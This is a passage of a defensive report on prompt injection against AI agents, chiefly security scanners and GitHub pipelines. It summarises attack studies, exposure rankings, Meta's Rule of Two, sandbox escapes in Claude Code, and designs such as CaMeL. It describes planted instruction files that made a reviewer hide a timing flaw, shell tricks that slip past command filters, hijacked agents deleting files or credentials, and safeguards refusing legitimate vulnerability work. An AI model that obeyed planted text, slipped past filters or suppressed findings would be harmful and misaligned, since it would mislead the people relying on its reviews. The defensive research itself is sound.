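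The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. RL-Hammer has a reward for variety, but it could earn that reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE, their own system, scores each successful attack from 0 to 1 by how fully known techniques explain it, and gives the attacking model a larger reward for a lower score. PIPETTE then trains the agent to check whether the text it has just read tries to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised.

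After this training, standard attacks in AgentDojo succeeded on average 0.48% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 0.43% against Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often on a separate set of 40 cases, with about 250 attempts per case. PIPETTE reduced the share of these cases that the genetic search broke from 17.5% to 2.5% on Llama, from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B, and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B.

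The increase from under 0.5% to 10% doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, because the two figures come from different models. Only Llama appears in both sets of results, and the adaptive search succeeded against it in one of 40 cases. Those 40 cases were also unusually hard to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against an unprotected model.

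Other limits work in the opposite direction. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters and no instructions specific to PIPETTE, and Hofer and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model would do better. The sample is also small, so four successes in 40 could come from a true rate of about 3% to 24%.

Human attackers also succeed against the large commercial models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition in which participants had to hijack an agent and hide this from its user. According to the organiser, Gray Swan, participants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Even a very resistant model would probably fail at least once in so many attempts, so the result shows that none of the models is immune, but not how likely a single attacker is to succeed.

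These studies are hard to combine because they differ in their models, tools, attackers and safeguards. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that isolates individual variables. A buyer would need this kind of test to tell whether a product is safer because of its model or its filter.

### What filters cost a scanner

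He and colleagues also compared existing defences on Qwen3-4B, using five kinds of ready-made attack. The table gives the average attack success rate and how often the agent finished the user's task.

| Defence | Attack succeeds | Task finished under attack | Task finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Labels around outside text (Spotlighting) | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
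| Filter (PromptGuard) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| Filter (PIGuard) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Action check (MELON) | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| Training (PIPETTE) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The developers of the winning system reported these results, which cover one small model. Both filters seem to do no harm when nobody attacks. During an attack, they discard the whole email or document, and the agent often can't finish its work. The attack success rate alone doesn't measure this loss. Under one kind of attack, PromptGuard let through 0.24% of attempts, but the agent finished 16% of its tasks, about half as many as with no defence.

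MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked. If the agent still proposes the same action, the action probably came from the planted text. The check can also block legitimate actions that depend on what the agent has read, which may be why the agent finished fewer tasks even without an attack.

Wang and colleagues found similar problems when they tested eight defences on tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. None gave strong protection while keeping the agent useful and fast. Some checks on actions tripled the cost, and others worked mostly by refusing early. Older benchmarks miss this because they put the whole task in the user's prompt, so a defence can ignore outside text and still score well.

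A security scanner depends on outside text more than almost any other agent, and much of its legitimate input looks malicious. The operator may want it to examine an exploit, a phishing email or a program that opens a reverse shell. A strict filter removes this evidence, but a looser one may also let through an injection written in the same style. A filter's false-alarm rate on ordinary email or web pages is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle malware, and the operator has to measure that rate on the scanner's own material.

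Attackers could exploit a filter that discards text by adding an obvious prompt injection to a malicious file, so that the filter withholds the file and the scanner never examines its code. The operator should therefore treat a blocked file like an unfinished analysis and hold back the package.

Safeguards against misuse, which are meant to stop users from getting the model's help with attacks, can also block legitimate vulnerability scanning. They do not protect the agent from injection. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's classifiers allow it to analyse source code but not to look for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Anthropic found that, in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. The company has temporarily made the cyber safeguards for Opus 5.5 more cautious while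 it works to reduce false alarms.

### Why better models do not replace isolation

Better training helps. If 20% of persistent attackers succeed against one model and 2% succeed against another, an operator who switches to the second removes most of that risk at little cost. But the attackers who still succeed can do as much damage as before if the agent holds the same passwords.

The injection figures also leave out attacks that contain no instruction for the model to resist, such as Vervier's fake sign-in page and the flawed password program that Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues used. PIPETTE's second check might not have stopped these attacks, because signing in to an application or opening an encrypted file serves the user's goal.

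Many researchers have therefore moved the main protection outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a convergence on this strategy between 2024 and 2026. External protections can also fail, as the flaws in Claude Code and Gemini CLI showed, but they don't depend on the model recognising an attack.

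## Which deployments are most exposed

No model resists every attack, so an operator's risk depends largely on who can supply text to the model, what the agent can reach, and whether anyone checks its actions before they happen. Willison and Meta have each reduced this to a short rule. The rules help identify dangerous agents, but most of the agents described so far break both, so ranking them by risk requires more detail.

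### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against combining three things in one agent:

- "Access to your private data"
- "Exposure to untrusted content"
- "The ability to externally communicate" in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data

An agent is exposed to data theft if it reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send data out. An attacker plants a request in the untrusted content, and the agent looks up the private data and sends it out. The theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data was sent out.

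Users who connect tools from different sources have no vendor to block the routes by which data could leak. A single tool can combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. GitHub's own MCP connector could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests that revealed their contents. Blocking every route is also hard because almost any web request can carry data, even one that loads an image.

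### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a limit. Its form comes partly from a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had compared to his trifecta. That guideline lets programmers combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

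- Property A is that the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- Property B is that it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
- Property C is that it "can change state or communicate externally".

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. Meta requires a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable check.

The main difference is in the third property, which in Meta's rule includes changing state. The trifecta describes only data theft, as Willison (2025) acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* when he welcomed Meta's version. It therefore leaves out the attack in PortSwigger's lab, where the web scanner deleted carlos's account but sent nothing to the attacker. Meta's rule covers that attack because deleting an account changes state. Meta's second property is also broader, since it includes systems that hold no private data but would cause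 harm if misused.

The rule applies to a session, which by Meta's definition starts with a fresh context. An agent that saves notes can carry planted text from one session to the next, so operators have to treat those notes as untrustworthy input too. Meta also lets an agent switch properties during a session. In its example, an agent first browses the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access and loses the ability to communicate. Any planted text stays in the agent's context after the switch. By Meta's definition, the agent should also lose the ability to change state, but the example leaves this out.

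### When two properties are enough

Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". In an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent with both properties can do harm even without access to private data. The jqwik incident fits his objection, because an agent that read the library's output and could edit files needed nothing more to delete a user's tests.

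One of the rule's authors replied that B covers any system that matters to the user, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the diagram's label to "lower risk". This definition of B makes the rule consistent but much stricter. A developer's own project matters to the developer, so nearly every useful coding agent has B and C and should not read strangers' text unattended.

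An attacker needs even less to get a false verdict. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers by running real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. In one attack, a pull request added code to protect a website against cross-site request forgery, but the time the code took to check a secret token could reveal how much of an attacker's guess was right. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file, where projects keep standing instructions for Claude, with a note that another team reviewed such checks.

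The workflow loaded this file from the stranger's pull request as if the project's owner had written it, and Claude did not report the flaw, which it did report when the file was absent. The attack did not need shell access or steal any secrets. It worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but not on Claude Opus 4.7.

An attacker therefore needs only property A to mislead a reviewer, provided that somebody relies on the review. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's response. That classification may suit a travel assistant, but people often decide whether to install a program based on a security scanner's response. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel, the Pillar Security researcher, also warned that attacks had already worked with only two of the properties present, but it does not name the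 research.

### The cases side by side

The table lists typical deployments, with the most exposed first. Exposure here means how easily an outsider can reach the agent and how much harm the agent can then do, regardless of how often attackers try.

| Deployment | Who can write the input | Can a stranger start a run? | Does a person watch? | Secrets within reach | Can it run code? | Outbound channel | Worst demonstrated result |
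|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue handler open to everyone | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes | No | API keys, project token | Often | Public comments, internet | Probably the unauthorised Cline release |
| Penetration-testing agent | Whoever controls the target | No | Rarely | Tester's environment variables | Yes | Connection to the target | Attacker's code ran in 176 of 180 tests |
| Automated pull request reviewer | Anyone with a GitHub account | Often | No | Depends on the trigger | Often | Public comments | API key and GitHub token published in a test |
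| Coding agent that reads error reports | Any visitor to the website | No | Sometimes | Developer's credentials | Yes | Internet | A security firm's code ran at real companies |
| Coding agent that reviews a library | The library's authors or an intruder | No | Sometimes | User's files and credentials | Yes | Depends on the sandbox | Malicious program ran in a test |
| Web scanner with a login | Users who can post on the site | Rarely | Rarely | Site login, internal services | Usually not | Comments on the site | Account deleted and key stolen in practice labs |
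| Research or email agent | Anyone who can publish a page or send an email | By email | Rarely | Whatever the user connects | Sometimes | Web requests, email, payments | Code run by Manus after an email |
| Package scanner | The package's publisher | Yes, by publishing | No | Usually none | Not needed | Not needed | Detection fell from 90% to 67% |

Two factors mostly determine this order. The first is whether a stranger can both write the agent's input and start its run. An attacker who can do both chooses when to attack, can retry after a failure and, on GitHub, can often read the agent's reply to see what went wrong. The second is whether the agent can run code where it has access to secrets, because one successful attack then gives the attacker access to other systems.

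Penetration-testing agents rank second, even though a stranger usually can't start them, because the attacker may control everything they read and their job gives them a reason to run what they find. Agents that read error reports rank below agents that review pull requests because the attacker has to wait for a developer to ask about the reports, but that difference is small. An agent that reviews pull requests would rank lower if its workflow withheld secrets from forks.

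Supervision gives less protection than it seems to. It prevents harm only if someone checks the action before it happens, and paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A model that approves actions can also fail in unexpected ways. Willison (2026) describes a case where Claude Code's auto mode allowed a command that started malware. Claude then detected the compromise, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped the malware.

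The outbound channel hardly separates the rows, since nearly every agent that holds a secret also has some way to publish it.

The last two places, held by the research agent and the package scanner, are the most debatable. A research agent belongs near the top if it has a shell and the user's passwords, but at the bottom if it only prints a summary. The package scanner ranks last because an attacker gains little from the scanner itself. But its mistakes affect everyone who installs the package, so it would rank much higher by harm to other people.

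### How one setting moves a deployment

Isbarov and colleagues tested a pull request reviewer that responds only to trusted authors. All nine attacks in this comparison succeeded without any defence, and none succeeded with the author filter. The filter also blocks honest outsiders, so the reviewer could no longer complete one of five ordinary review tasks. The researchers note that the result partly reflects their choice of attacks, because all nine came from people outside the trusted list. The filter does not protect against a malicious instruction file that the project has already accepted.

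A maintainer can make a similar change to an issue handler by removing the setting that lets anyone trigger it. This would move the first deployment in the table only to about the middle, because a stranger can still write an issue and hope that a maintainer starts the agent on it, as in the attack on GitHub Copilot. The attacker would then have to persuade a person for each attempt.

Settings can also make a deployment more exposed. Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini reviewer's trigger to pull_request_target, which exposes secrets, and the theft of the Gemini API key depended on that exposure. A maintainer who wants automatic reviews of outside contributions has an ordinary reason to make the same change.

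Exposure also depends on the platform. The researchers put the same kind of request to steal a token in pull request descriptions on three sites. It failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. They suspect that the agent on Hugging Face treats the description like the operator's instructions, but they did not confirm this.

### How many public workflows are exposed

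The best-known figure is Aikido's count of at least five affected Fortune 500 companies, but it can't be converted into a rate because Aikido does not say how many companies it examined. Daelman adds that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploit paths and that some attacks required a collaborator's permissions.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did a much larger study, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They built a program that reads workflow files and traces text from issues, comments and pull requests into a model's prompt, and from the model's answer into later commands. They ran it on 13,392 public workflows that use AI, from 10,792 repositories.

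The program found a path for outside text in 881 workflows. In 362 of these, an effective check kept strangers from using it. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows. In 429 of the 496, the attacker could use the title or text of an issue.

In most of these workflows (419), a later script acts on the model's answer, for example by choosing a label for an issue. In 103, a stranger's text goes straight into the prompt of an agent that can itself use tools, and 26 workflows have both weaknesses. The possible harm therefore ranges from a wrong label to a command run in the shell.

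The exploitable share also varies greatly between the components that maintainers use to add AI to a workflow:

| Component | Workflows in the sample | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The most likely reason is the default setting. The Claude Code and Codex components do not run for people without write access unless a maintainer changes this, and the other two had no such check. Maintainers rarely add one themselves. Of the 881 workflows with a path for outside text, 335 had an effective check built into the component, but maintainers had written one in only 56. The comparison is uneven, though, because AI Inference only returns text and people use it for different jobs.

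These shares may not hold for all of GitHub. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that mention the Claude Code component, nearly six times as many as in the earlier sample. They also found about 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Gemini CLI. Nobody has checked how many of the additional files let strangers in.

### Why exposure is not compromise

Wang, Hou and colleagues analysed files and did not attack the projects or look for victims. A workflow may look exploitable in its file but never run. Of the 343 cases that nobody had reported before, the researchers prioritised 187 whose repositories had at least one star, GitHub's form of bookmark, or a record of a successful run. The other 156 apparently had neither. Maintainers responded about 26 workflows. Eleven of these were in projects with fewer than ten stars, but one was in OpenAI's Codex repository.

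The model may also refuse. Isbarov and colleagues tried attacks through the text of issues and pull requests in 30 combinations of attack and model, and only 4 worked. Attacks through instruction files such as CLAUDE.md worked in 14 of 18 combinations. The researchers ran each attack only five times, so a failure does not show that the model is safe.

On the other hand, Wang, Hou and colleagues may have missed many vulnerable workflows. Their program looks for workflows that paste outside text into a prompt. It does not count those that pass only an issue's number and let the agent fetch the text, a design the researchers recommend as safer. But in Aikido's tests, this design did not protect Claude workflows that were open to everyone. The program also does not look for malicious instruction files in pull requests.

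The Cline release is the only pipeline case described here in which an intruder probably used such a weakness against a real project. The lack of other cases is only mildly reassuring, because a company may not notice or announce the theft of a token.

Researchers' choice of targets also biases the evidence. Anyone can read workflow files in public repositories, and the program took only about 12 minutes to analyse all 13,392. Outsiders cannot survey companies' email assistants or internal scanners this way, so much of the research concerns GitHub, open-source tools and a few famous products. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that worked. Issue handlers rank high because of what a stranger can do to them, but the amount of evidence about them partly reflects how easy they are to study.

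Operators who judge a deployment by simulated tests may overlook weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Isbarov and colleagues compared live tests with three simulators, using 69 ways to attack a pipeline. Of the 14 attacks that worked in the live tests, AgentDojo predicted 4 and the other two simulators predicted none. The simulators had not been designed for pipelines and did not reproduce details such as where GitHub's machines store a token.

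## Isolation practices and what each one stops

An operator who can't prevent every injection can still decide where the agent runs, what it can reach and which actions need a check first. Each of these limits stops only some attacks, and most have failed at least once in practice.

### Disposable machines and containers

Operators can start a fresh virtual machine or container for each task and delete it when the task ends. A virtual machine has its own operating system. A container starts faster but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker out. Without such an escape, a hijacked agent can damage only what is inside the virtual machine or container. For *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of open-source agents, the security company Adversa AI had the coding agent SWE-agent run a command that deletes everything it can reach. The command ran inside the container, and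 a marker file on the host was unchanged.

A disposable machine does not protect anything the operator puts inside it. Developers often want an agent to edit their real project, so they share the project's folder with the machine, and sometimes their cloud passwords too. The machine also does not stop data from being sent over the network or false findings from appearing in the agent's report.

Some products isolate only the commands the model writes, while the harness runs on the user's machine outside the sandbox. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes one of two flaws that this split led to in Claude Code. Claude Code's settings can contain hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at moments such as the start of a session. The sandbox failed to protect one settings file if that file did not exist at startup. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and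 add a hook, which then ran with the host's privileges the next time the user started Claude Code. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2.

NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* describes the other flaw, which involved symlinks, folder entries that redirect to another location. A sandboxed program could create a symlink pointing outside the project. When the harness later wrote to that path, it followed the link and changed a file elsewhere on the user's machine without asking the user. Neither the program nor the harness could have written there alone. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-39861* adds that reliable exploitation required untrusted content in Claude Code's context, which is normal for an agent that reviews strangers' code. Version 2.1.64 fixed the flaw, but OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) records another sandbox escape that affected versions from 2.1.38 until 2.1.163.

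An operator can run the harness inside the disposable machine as well, so that if the harness follows a bad link or runs a planted hook, it harms only that machine. The operator still has to check any files copied back, because a hook in a saved project folder could run later on a machine that isn't disposable.

Users can also switch the isolation off. Adversa tested SWE-agent and OpenHands, which use containers by default but each have a documented local mode that runs commands directly on the host. In that mode, both agents ran the destructive test commands. According to Adversa, people use local mode on laptops and build servers because containers are inconvenient.

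### Egress control

An operator can limit where an agent sends data by routing its traffic through a firewall or proxy that connects only to listed addresses. The firewall or proxy has to run outside the agent's machine, because an attacker with administrator rights on that machine could switch it off. A package scanner may need to reach only the package registry and the model provider. If planted text makes it try to upload a file to any other server, or download a second program from one, the connection fails.

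An allowlist is less useful when the attacker controls an address that has to be on it. In the CAI experiment, the reverse shell connected back to the server under test, which the agent had to reach to do its job. Attackers can also use an allowed site where strangers can publish, such as GitHub or Hugging Face. A proxy can check the account, project and type of request as well as the domain, but only if it decrypts the traffic. Domain lookups need a limit too, because the name an agent looks up can carry data to whoever runs that domain.

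In July 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that security-testing agents had reached real organisations through misconfigured test environments. Operators can catch some of these mistakes by trying to reach a forbidden address from the agent's machine before starting the agent.

### Secrets behind a broker

An operator can prevent a hijacked agent from leaking an API key by giving the key to a broker instead of the agent. The broker is a separate program that receives the agent's requests, checks them, adds the key and forwards them, so the key never appears in the agent's context, environment variables or files. In the variant of the CAI attack that stole an API key, this would have kept the key from the hostile server.

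The attacker can still use the key through the broker while the agent is running. PortSwigger's labs show the same problem with a login, where the scanner could delete carlos's account without revealing his password. A broker that forwards every request therefore prevents only the theft of the key. To also limit misuse, the broker needs narrow rules, such as letting the agent read the issues in one project but not edit them.

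The broker also has to run where the agent can't access it. If both run on the same machine under the same user account, the agent's shell may be able to read the key from the broker's process, and the broker could fail as GitHub Copilot's filter did.

Adversa AI suggests a quicker measure for developers who run agents on their own computers, which is to start the agent with a temporary home folder so that programs no longer find the login keys and cloud passwords in the real one. Adversa ranks this as the strongest of its stopgaps because it is always on. But it changes only where programs look by default. If the agent still runs under the developer's account, a planted command can open the real folder by its full path. Running the agent under a separate user account without permission to read that folder prevents this.

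### Read-only and short-lived tokens

Some tasks need a token that the agent can use directly. If the token is read-only, a hijacked agent can't use it to delete files, change code or publish a release. The agent can still read whatever the token covers, so an attacker could steal a private project's code if there is also a way to send it out. The read-only limit also applies only to the service that issued the token. In the Angular flaw that Khan described, the job's token was read-only, but the job could write to a cache that more privileged jobs used.

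A short-lived token stops working after a set time, even if nobody notices it was stolen. Using one would probably have prevented the unauthorised Cline release, because the token that Cline failed to revoke would have expired before the intruder used it.

Token expiry does not protect against an attacker who uses a stolen token immediately, as an automated attack like the one on CAI could. It also does not protect against an attacker who can still run code in the job that requests tokens, because they can wait for a new one.

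### Limits on who can start a run

A pipeline can ignore events from people the maintainers don't trust. In the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, such a filter stopped all nine attacks.

Adversa demonstrated in its laboratory what can happen without one. In its scenario, a contributor sends a pull request to a company whose coding agent, Plandex, checks every pull request without supervision. The request changes the project's build file so that running the tests deletes the machine's cloud credentials. Plandex reads the build file and runs the tests, as any reviewer might, deleting the credentials. Adversa advises companies not to run agents on pull requests from forks.

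Limiting who can start the agent does not control who wrote the text it reads. A trusted maintainer can still assign the agent an issue that a stranger wrote, as in the attack on GitHub Copilot. The limit also does not protect a penetration-testing agent or a package scanner, because the operator already starts every run and the attacker wrote the material being examined.

### Filters on commands

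Many coding agents check each command before running it. Some block commands on a list of dangerous ones, and others run commands on a list of safe ones without approval. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) explains that lists of safe commands fail because a normally harmless program can do harm if an attacker influences the options the agent gives it. Developers can't forbid all options without breaking the commands, and to forbid only the dangerous ones, they would have to know every option of every program on the list.

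Adversa found a second weakness, which affects lists of dangerous commands. A filter checks the command as the model wrote it, but before running it, the shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any commands nested inside. The command the filter approved may therefore differ from the one that runs.

Adversa's main result is that 10 of 11 popular open-source agents were exploitable. Only five of those agents had a command filter, so at most five filters failed.

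| Protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that reads the raw command | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Nearly everything got through, including 16 of 16 test commands on opencode and 22 of 23 on Goose |
| Filter that first splits the command into parts | Cline (optional), Roo Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 got through |
| The user's approval, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No check once the user turns on automatic execution |
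| Container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Held until the user switched to local mode |
| Filter that interprets the command much as the shell does | Continue | 0 of 21 ran without permission |

Cline's result depends on its settings. When it used a command blocklist without an allowlist, 8 of the 13 got through.

An attack also succeeds only if the model writes the dangerous command and the agent is set to run it without approval. In Adversa's live tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused direct requests to delete files but often wrote the same commands when a build file or documentation page made them look routine. Adversa sells AI security and did not test closed products such as Cursor.

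Continue, the agent that did best, examines nested commands and asks the user whenever a command contains a variable or passes text to a program that can run it. In its default mode, it blocked or asked about all 24 commands in the live test. With automatic approval on, 18 of the 24 ran or would have run, because the filter relies on the user to judge doubtful commands. Continue also asks about many harmless commands, and Adversa expects this to push developers towards automatic approval.

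Even a filter that interpreted every command correctly would probably not have stopped Friendly Fire, where the command itself was harmless in form.

### Human approval

A person who approves each risky action can stop an attack if the request shows the danger and the person reads it. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that many people stop reading. In the company's study with paid testers, the share who refused a clearly dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The share of such commands that auto mode's classifier blocked stayed about the same throughout. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that is weak evidence by itself because most prompts are probably harmless.

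Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

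Neither figure measures how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use, because both are shares of flagged sessions. The comparison is also not an experiment. People who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is riskier. If the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage. Anthropic gives no separate figure for harm caused by planted text.

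An attacker may also be able to get around the approval. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a hijacked coding agent that would need approval to download a malicious package, so it adds a line to the code that needs the package and leaves the developer to install it when the program fails. Adversa found that an attacker's repository could include a settings file for Aider that turned on automatic testing and set the test command, which then ran after the user accepted the first edit.

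Approval seems more useful when the agent asks rarely and about something a person can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably poor, but the difference suggests that people do read the plans. An operator could have a person approve the plan and the few irreversible steps, such as publishing a release, and rely on the other limits for everything else.

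### Separating reading from acting

The practices above limit an agent that both reads untrusted content and acts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead propose a rule for dividing the work: once a model has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to varying degrees, but none of them lets an agent do arbitrary tasks.

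| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads untrusted content | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
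| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads but has no tools | Falsify the values that the reader returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and the program handles the untrusted content | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once the model has acted on it | Influence the steps before the removal |

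Context minimisation mainly protects against planted text that users paste into their own prompts. The other five address content that the agent fetches.

For a scanner, the most useful part of these designs is a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. This reader can't run a command, however persuasive the planted text is, but its answer could carry the attacker's instructions to a model that has tools. The operator can prevent this by limiting the answer to fixed fields, such as a verdict from a short list and a line number, and using an ordinary program to reject everything else. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of a coding agent, the reader turns outside documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Planted instructions would be unlikely to survive this, but the coding agent also loses every explanation and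 example in the documentation.

GitHub's agentic workflows apply a similar separation to build pipelines. The agent works in a job that can read the project but not change it, and it records any comment or change it proposes. A separate job with write access checks the proposal against the workflow's limits before carrying it out. A hijacked agent therefore can't push code if the workflow only allows comments. An allowed comment can still contain false statements or any secret the agent has read, so the agent's job should not hold secrets.

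### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system that writes a program in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains how CaMeL works and what happens when several such agents cooperate. Ilia Shumailov worked on both the original system and the 2026 paper.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of all job applicants. A privileged model receives this request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program that fetches the records, has a quarantined model without tools summarise them, and sends the summary to Julie. The privileged model never receives the records, so an instruction hidden in one of them can't add a step to the program. While the program runs, an interpreter tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, it can apply rules, for example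 that private data may go only to people with permission to read it.

CaMeL protects agents well in tests, but they complete fewer tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing defence, CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded against the small model GPT-4o-mini from 30.66% to 0%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 63.54% to 29.97%. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) revised their attacks to get past each of ten defences in *AutoDojo*. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

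CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a set of professional tasks, with one agent delegating work to four others. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, and stronger models are probably better at that. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, and a company that adopts CaMeL would have to do the same.

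In a separate security test, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might succeed.

All the attacks that still worked exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration using the job applicant request, each of three agents used CaMeL. The coordinating agent included the summary containing the attacker's text in its instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator's instructions as its user's, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by passing untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. With this change,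 no attack succeeded, and the share of completed tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

Planted text can also influence an agent without adding a step to its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which a false reading of the screen leads the agent to follow whichever branch of its legitimate plan suits the attacker. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) made agents mistake an attacker's data for trusted facts, such as who had written a comment. The attack worked up to 50% of the time against defences that had stopped nearly all planted instructions.

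A plan written in advance also suits some scanning tasks better than others. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often when the user let the content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list. A penetration test is similar, because the tester's next step depends on what the server has just returned. A package scanner can follow the same steps for every package, so its developers can write the plan once.

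### What official bodies advise

The UK NCSC's advice is closest to these designs. It tells developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens. The US agency NIST has focused on measurement and wants evaluations in which the attacker adapts.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language-model applications. OWASP recommends filtering and labelling outside content, restricting permissions and requiring human approval for risky actions. It separately lists the risk of "excessive agency", which means giving an application more tools, permissions or independence than a task needs. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published advice on AI in industrial systems. The advice makes people responsible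 for decisions that affect safety.

These practices work together, but a company that treats them as equally important could put its effort in the wrong place. Labels failed in the CAI experiment, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Restricted permissions should come first because they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

### A scanner for third-party packages

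The design below is for a company that wants to check every outside package before its developers may install it. Only one of the design's six stages uses a language model.

| Stage | What it receives | Permissions | What a successful attack could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | A package name and version | Can reach only the registry; no secrets | Deliver a malicious package, as the scanner expects |
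| Static check | The package's files | No network; disposable machine | Exploit a flaw in the unpacking or analysis program, inside that machine |
| Reading by a model | The text of the files | No tools; a broker calls the model provider | Return a false answer in the correct format |
| Test run | The package | No real network or secrets; disposable virtual machine | Hide its behaviour, or try to escape |
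| Decision | Results of the three checks | No network | Get a release by deceiving all three checks |
| Report | The decision and fixed fields | A short-lived token for posting to one page | Post a wrong result in the correct format |

An ordinary program downloads the package without installing it, because installation can start scripts. It records a checksum, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, so developers later receive the exact version the scanner examined. Another program unpacks the files and looks for known warning signs, such as a script that runs during installation.

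The model reads each file in a fresh context. It returns one of three verdicts, one of eight categories of problem and a line number. If it returns anything else, the harness records a failed check. The harness identifies each file by its number in the package rather than its name, because the package's author chose the name and could have planted text in it.

Even fixed fields can leak a little information. With line numbers up to 65,536, one answer has

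3 × 8 × 65,536 = 1,572,864

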